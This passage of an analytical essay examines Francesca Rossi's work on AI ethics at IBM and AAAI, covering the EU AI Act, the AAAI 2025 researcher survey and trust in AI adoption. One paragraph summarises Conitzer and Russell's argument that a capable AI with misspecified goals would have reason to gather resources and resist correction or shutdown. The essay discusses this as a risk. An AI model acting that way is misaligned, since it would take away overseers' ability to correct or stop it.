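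IBM can reasonably argue that it kept to its wording. Krishna gave up "general purpose" products, and a system built to one ministry's specification is arguably not general purpose. Comparing a suspect's photograph with a police database is also very different from scanning everyone in a street. But in September 2020 IBM had described one-to-many matching, the kind the Home Office ordered, as the type most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Readers of both statements could fairly have expected IBM to stay out of this market and would not have guessed how much room it had left itself.

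The contract also tests the review process. By Rossi's description, a project like this should have gone to the board, which might have approved it on condition that the platform could not handle video. Alternatively, the Home Office may never have asked for video. The reply that Wilding quotes does not mention the board, so the public cannot tell whether the review changed anything. The rule of one standard worldwide raises a further doubt, since IBM made its promise to American politicians. Under that rule, IBM should be as willing to build this platform for an American police force as for a British one, or should have refused both.

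### The European expert group

Rossi has also worked on rules for companies other than her own. From 2018 to 2020 she belonged to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members included philosophers, sociologists and consumer advocates. By her count fewer than ten were AI experts. She told ACM ByteCast that at the first meeting they had 52 ideas of what AI was, so they had to write a separate document defining it. The group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 set seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

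- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, attacked the guidelines that same month in a Der Tagesspiegel article entitled "Ethics washing made in Europe". He complained that industry had dominated the group, which had only four ethicists, and that the text was deliberately vague. He had helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state, but other members had insisted on removing the term "red lines". Like Ryan, he thought that machines cannot be trustworthy, and he called the phrase "trustworthy AI" a marketing story. He still considered the guidelines the best of their kind in the world.

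Rossi stresses that the group was varied and worked independently of the Commission, but this does not address Metzinger's complaint about companies such as hers. Part of that complaint was a fear that companies would use ethics to delay binding law. In 2021, however, the Commission proposed a law that, as Rossi points out, adopted the group's notion of trustworthy AI. The Commission added legal obligations and levels of risk that the group had not written. The resulting AI Act restored one of Metzinger's red lines by banning social scoring, but it left out another because it does not cover military systems.

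### Risk in the use and risk in the model

In the op-ed, Rossi says that risk comes from how a technology is used, not from the technology itself, and that IBM therefore assesses each use separately. Much of the AI Act takes the same approach. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including most live facial recognition by police in public places. Uses that can seriously affect people's lives, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers, count as high-risk and carry extra duties. Most other AI is subject to few rules or none.

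This makes sense for many products. The same language model can suggest a recipe or rank job applicants, and only the ranking can keep someone from getting a job. But Rossi's principle does not explain a second part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) overview explains that the Council and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, and that the Act regulates these models by their capabilities. Their makers have duties that apply before anyone has chosen a use. They must document the models, inform the companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

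A bank that builds a loan assistant on another company's model cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, so the model's maker has to do part of the work of managing risk. Some abilities, such as finding security holes in software, are also dangerous because so many people can use them in ways the maker never sees. Rossi partly accepts this reasoning. On ACM ByteCast, she traced most risks to how people use AI and to the technology's limits, such as factual errors. IBM also publishes a catalogue of more than 60 risks from AI models, which suggests that it doesn't attribute all the risk to how people use them.

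IBM urges governments to regulate "AI risk and not AI algorithms" and opposes licences for AI developers. Light rules for model makers would suit IBM because it makes its own Granite models. But it also sells systems to banks and other clients whose uses may count as high-risk, so regulating uses could also work against its interests. A law that covers both models and uses fits the evidence better than Rossi's principle alone.

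By late 2026, the EU AI Act's rules for models were further along than its rules for uses. Model makers' duties began in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The first eight bans on uses have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that produces sexual images of children or of people who have not consented, has applied since 2 December 2026. In 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

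One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply. Rossi had warned in May 2024 that the European standards bodies would have to work very fast, or companies would not know what to do. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk AI. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly provided more time. Companies that share this view may welcome the wait. Until the end of 2027, an applicant refused by a bank's program must rely on older laws about discrimination and personal data, and on whatever review the bank and its suppliers choose to carry out.

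## Talks at AI conferences and the World Economic Forum

Rossi does not expect law alone to protect people like that applicant. Rafai (2024), *Interview with Francesca Rossi*, took place at the International Joint Conference on AI (IJCAI), one of the field's main research meetings. Rossi called regulation essential but said it moves much more slowly than the technology, so companies also need their own rules, along with standards, certification and audits. The delay to the AI Act supports her point about speed, but late standards helped cause that delay, so the other measures she listed can be just as slow.

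They also discussed the purpose of AI research and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims for 2030 such as ending poverty and acting on climate change. Rossi was unsure whether the world could reach them all in time, partly because that also takes political will. She values the goals because they give researchers a purpose besides scientific interest and encourage people to start from a human need instead of patching a system after it has caused trouble. In 2022 she co-chaired the first IJCAI track that linked AI projects to the goals.

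The goals can conflict, as Rossi's example of climate change shows. AI can help scientists analyse climate data, but training large models takes a lot of energy. Rossi pointed to research on models that perform as well using less energy. Each model would be cleaner, but people also use cheaper models more, so total energy consumption could still rise.

### The duties of researchers

Rossi recalled on ACM ByteCast that some years ago, a speaker at an AI conference who was asked how a new method would affect society could answer, "I'm just a researcher in AI," and leave the rest to somebody else. She said this answer is no longer acceptable, and that researchers must know the possible effects of their work and be able to answer questions about them. AAAI, the society she led, asks authors to discuss the ethical implications of their work in each conference paper.

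An example in *Future of AI Research*, the AAAI (2025) report on a study Rossi led, supports her. Flipping a sign in the program of a system meant to avoid toxic molecules made it design highly toxic ones. A policy expert would probably have missed this danger, but the people who wrote the program were well placed to see it. It is harder to say what someone who improves a general learning method should foresee, since others may use it for almost anything. Unless someone checks the ethics section, a careless researcher can fill it with a paragraph of generalities. Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who led the report's chapter on ethics and safety, ask whether reviewers need training to judge these statements and whether AI research, which has rarely gone through ethics review, should do so.

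Rossi also told Rafai that AAAI's policy bars tools such as ChatGPT from being authors, because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. Researchers may use these tools but should say so. The policy relies on honesty, and by 2024 she was seeing people use AI to write parts of papers and even parts of peer reviews. In July 2026 she moderated a panel on the problem. *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) lists topics including duplicate submissions reworded by a language model, a growing mass of poor AI-generated research, and tools developed for AAAI's 2026 conference to find "twin" papers.

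### Tests made for people

Rossi also objected on the podcast to judging language models by exams written for people, such as the bar exam for lawyers. She said that machines, unlike people, have almost unlimited and nearly perfect memory. Her objection applies to more than memory. An exam tests a small part of what a lawyer does, and examiners can guess at the rest because in people these abilities tend to occur together. Someone who knows enough contract law to pass can normally follow a client's story too, but a machine may have one ability without the other. As an example, Rossi told Brodsky in *Beyond big models*, an IBM article about the AAAI survey, that some models could solve Olympiad problems in mathematics but still failed at arithmetic that a schoolchild could do.

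Rossi prefers shared tests made for machines. She said ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, first gave researchers an agreed way to compare image systems, although they later found faults in it. The AAAI report's chapter on evaluation, led by Karen Myers of the research institute SRI International, describes similar faults in tests for language models. Questions can leak into the training data, developers can tune a model to the test, and a model's score does little to predict how well people will work with it.

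Rossi's objection is weaker when the test closely resembles the job. For example, a hospital that wants software to read scans can try it on its own scans. The objection also has little force for problems nobody has solved, since no model can have memorised the answer.

### The 2025 survey of AI researchers

Rossi announced *Future of AI Research* at AAAI's 2025 conference, as her presidency ended, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). She had picked 24 experienced researchers, who worked with her from summer 2024 to spring 2025. The report has 17 chapters, on subjects from reasoning, agents and hardware to sustainability and geopolitics. AAAI also surveyed the wider research community and received 475 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students.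 Some of the results were:

| Opinion | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|
| Scaling up current approaches is unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 76% |
| Human-level reasoning will need at least half of its techniques to be symbolic | 62% |
| Neither factuality nor trustworthiness will be solved soon | about 60% |
| Trustworthiness, as currently formulated, is ill-defined | 59% |
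| A lack of rigour in evaluating AI is holding back research | 75% |
| Organisations will be reluctant to deploy AI without more convincing evaluation | 58% |

The fourth row is awkward for Rossi, who had spent a decade promoting trustworthy AI. Some respondents added that nobody should call a system trustworthy without saying for what purpose. That fits her view that risk depends on use, and it suggests that the label is little help to a buyer without a list of tested properties.

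The first row made headlines. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described its figure as 76 percent of all 475 respondents. That is probably wrong, because people chose which topics to answer. Just over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other embodied AI. The percentages in the ethics chapter, such as 58.75 and 49.38, are consistent with a group of 160. People who chose a topic may also have had stronger views on it than those who skipped it.

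Fortune (2025) contrasted the survey with forecasts by company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AGI could arrive as early as 2026, and the magazine observed that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Academics are not neutral either, since many built careers on methods that large models have displaced.

The pessimism about factuality was justified at the time. At the end of 2024, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic correctly answered fewer than half of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. But this score does not measure how often a model misleads people, because a model that admits it does not know does less harm than one that guesses. The AAAI report lists telling users about uncertainty as one way to make AI easier to understand.

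The doubts about reasoning have not held up well. Rossi told Brodsky that to get near AGI, models must "truly understand, not just predict", but models can now do work that used to require understanding, however it is defined. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and AI has since solved some open problems in mathematics.

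Rossi can still claim some support from mathematics. Some AI systems write proofs that can be verified by Lean, a program that checks every logical step. She had suggested a similar division of labour to Brodsky, in which a language model proposes an answer and a symbolic program checks whether it makes sense. But finding a proof is usually harder than checking it, and the language model finds it, so symbolic methods seem to deserve less than half the credit. The survey's wording is also open to interpretation, because developers have made models bigger but have also trained them to reason at length, given them tools and set them to work in teams. A respondent who meant that size alone would not be enough may have been right, though few readers of the headline would have expected what happened over the next 20 months.

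Whether any of this is AGI depends on the definition, as Rossi has also said. In a piece for the University of California, Johnson describes a comment in Nature in which four San Diego scholars argue that machines have already reached the general intelligence Alan Turing imagined. Johnson mentions a test in which people took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time. Rossi's objection to human exams applies to that result too, because a machine may imitate conversation very well and still lack other abilities. Solving open problems is better evidence of ability, but only in mathematics.

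Since December 2025 Rossi and her colleagues have revisited the report in video panels. *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) lists "why we shouldn't imitate human reasoning in AI models" among the topics of the panel on reasoning, which Rossi moderated. The speakers were Holger Hoos and Subbarao Kambhampati, two of the three leaders of the report's reasoning chapter. In that chapter they note that reasoning with guarantees is hard for people, which is a good reason to build machines that do it differently. This seems to count against Rossi's own project, which uses fast and slow solvers modelled on human thought. Her best defence is that the design copies how people divide work between intuition and careful thought, while the slow solver can be as exact as needed and doesn't have to reason as people do.

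### From biased data to extreme risks

In 2019 Rossi told ACM that trust requires AI to be fair and explainable and its producers to be transparent. By 2024 she was also discussing the risks of generative AI, which produces text and images. The risks included factual errors, deepfakes that could disrupt elections, and students who learn nothing because they have AI write their essays. Older problems such as bias remained. She told Chace that developers used to select their training data more carefully and could at least try to limit bias, whereas generative models are trained on much of the internet.

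To catch factual errors, Rossi advises checking the answer against a trusted source. This works for a chatbot, but an agent that books, buys or deletes things may have acted before anyone checks. Researchers who answered the AAAI survey's questions on agents partly anticipated this problem. Of these, 59 percent named a lack of interpretability as a challenge for teams of agents built on language models, and 51 percent named security.

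Rossi considers full autonomy a misuse where the setting calls for human oversight, but she does not oppose it everywhere. One of the medical uses that most interests her is a device that predicts an epileptic seizure from sensor data and releases a substance to lessen it. Nobody could approve each dose in time, so people have to oversee such devices earlier, when they test them and set their limits.

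When the hosts of ACM ByteCast asked Rossi which issues kept her awake at night, she did not mention losing control of advanced AI or pausing its development. The Future of Life Institute, whose scientific advisory board she had joined nearly a decade earlier, had called for a pause in an open letter the year before. Her interest in the institute's work had long been practical. After its 2017 conference, which produced the Asilomar principles for beneficial AI, she said in the institute's *Francesca Rossi Interview* that she had most enjoyed the days on the research agenda and on what people were doing to make AI more ethical.

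In a chapter of Rossi's own report, Conitzer and Russell make the case for worrying about more distant dangers. People find it very hard to state exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, so AI systems would probably end up with goals that differ from ours. Having more resources and not being switched off help with almost any goal. A system more capable than people would therefore have reason to resist correction, and might succeed.

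Rossi attributes many of the risks to the limits of the technology, and one could count this among them. But her remedy, to know the limits and check the results, assumes that people can still correct the system when they find a mistake. Her doubts about AGI don't settle the matter either, because even if scaling alone would not lead to AGI, other methods might. She told Brodsky that AI should "augment human intelligence, not replace it", but a company can ignore this advice about what to build.

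The harm that AI already does is a better reason for her emphasis. Conitzer and Russell report a suspicion that companies talk up extreme outcomes to make their products seem important and to distract from present damage. They doubt that companies gain much from claims that their technology could end humanity, but they agree that immediate harms deserve attention. They also consider the split between the two camps artificial, and 56 percent of those who answered the survey's ethics questions wanted the camps to coordinate better. The camps already agree on some things. Digital Watch's *Town Hall*, an account of a World Economic Forum session on AI ethics, describes panellists' shared frustration with superficial approaches. The panellists included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute behind the pause letter, and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies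 AI's present effects on society.

Rossi's focus on present harms is reasonable for someone who reviews a company's products, but less adequate for the president of a worldwide society of AI researchers.

### Using AI without trusting it

Rossi has also written for the World Economic Forum, where she argued for giving ethics priority in AI development. The Forum, whose readers largely run companies and governments, has also published a commercial version of this argument by another writer. *The trust imperative* (2025) claims that bias, misinformation and opaque decisions have made companies more cautious about adopting AI. Rossi was still making a similar claim in 2025, that people will not widely adopt AI they distrust.

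Figures from companies give that claim little support. SAS (2025), which sells AI software and sponsored the study it cites, reports that 65 percent of organisations already used AI and another 32 percent planned to within a year. Distrust may cost companies money, as SAS also warns, but only 3 percent of organisations neither used AI nor planned to within a year.

Surveys that ask the same people about trust and use are more informative. For a study published in 2025, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. They found that 66 percent used AI regularly but only 46 percent were willing to trust it, so at least 20 percent regularly used AI without being willing to trust it. The pattern is clearer among software developers. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84 percent used AI tools or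 planned to, while 46 percent distrusted the accuracy of the results and 33 percent trusted it.

Developers can work this way because they can run the code and see whether it fails. People need less trust when they can easily check the result. A patient can't test a chatbot's diagnosis like this, and Rossi's claim may well hold in that case. The claim also has some support across countries, since Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging economies both trust and use AI more than people in rich ones. Trust may lead to use there, but the reverse is also possible, or younger populations may explain both.

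Distrust has not stopped AI from spreading, though it probably slows some uses. People who are uneasy about AI sometimes use it anyway. GW Today's *Researchers at the Heart of AI Look to the Future* cites a Pew study in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the AAAI survey, more AI researchers complained about poor evaluation than expected it to make organisations reluctant to deploy AI. Myers reads this gap as a sign that companies may be rushing AI into use without suitable tests.

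People can also rely on AI too much. In the Melbourne study, two-thirds of the employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without checking its accuracy. Rossi told Rafai that one purpose of her team's work on nudging is to keep people from "overtrusting" AI. Her argument about adoption does not address people who overtrust AI, because they have already adopted it.
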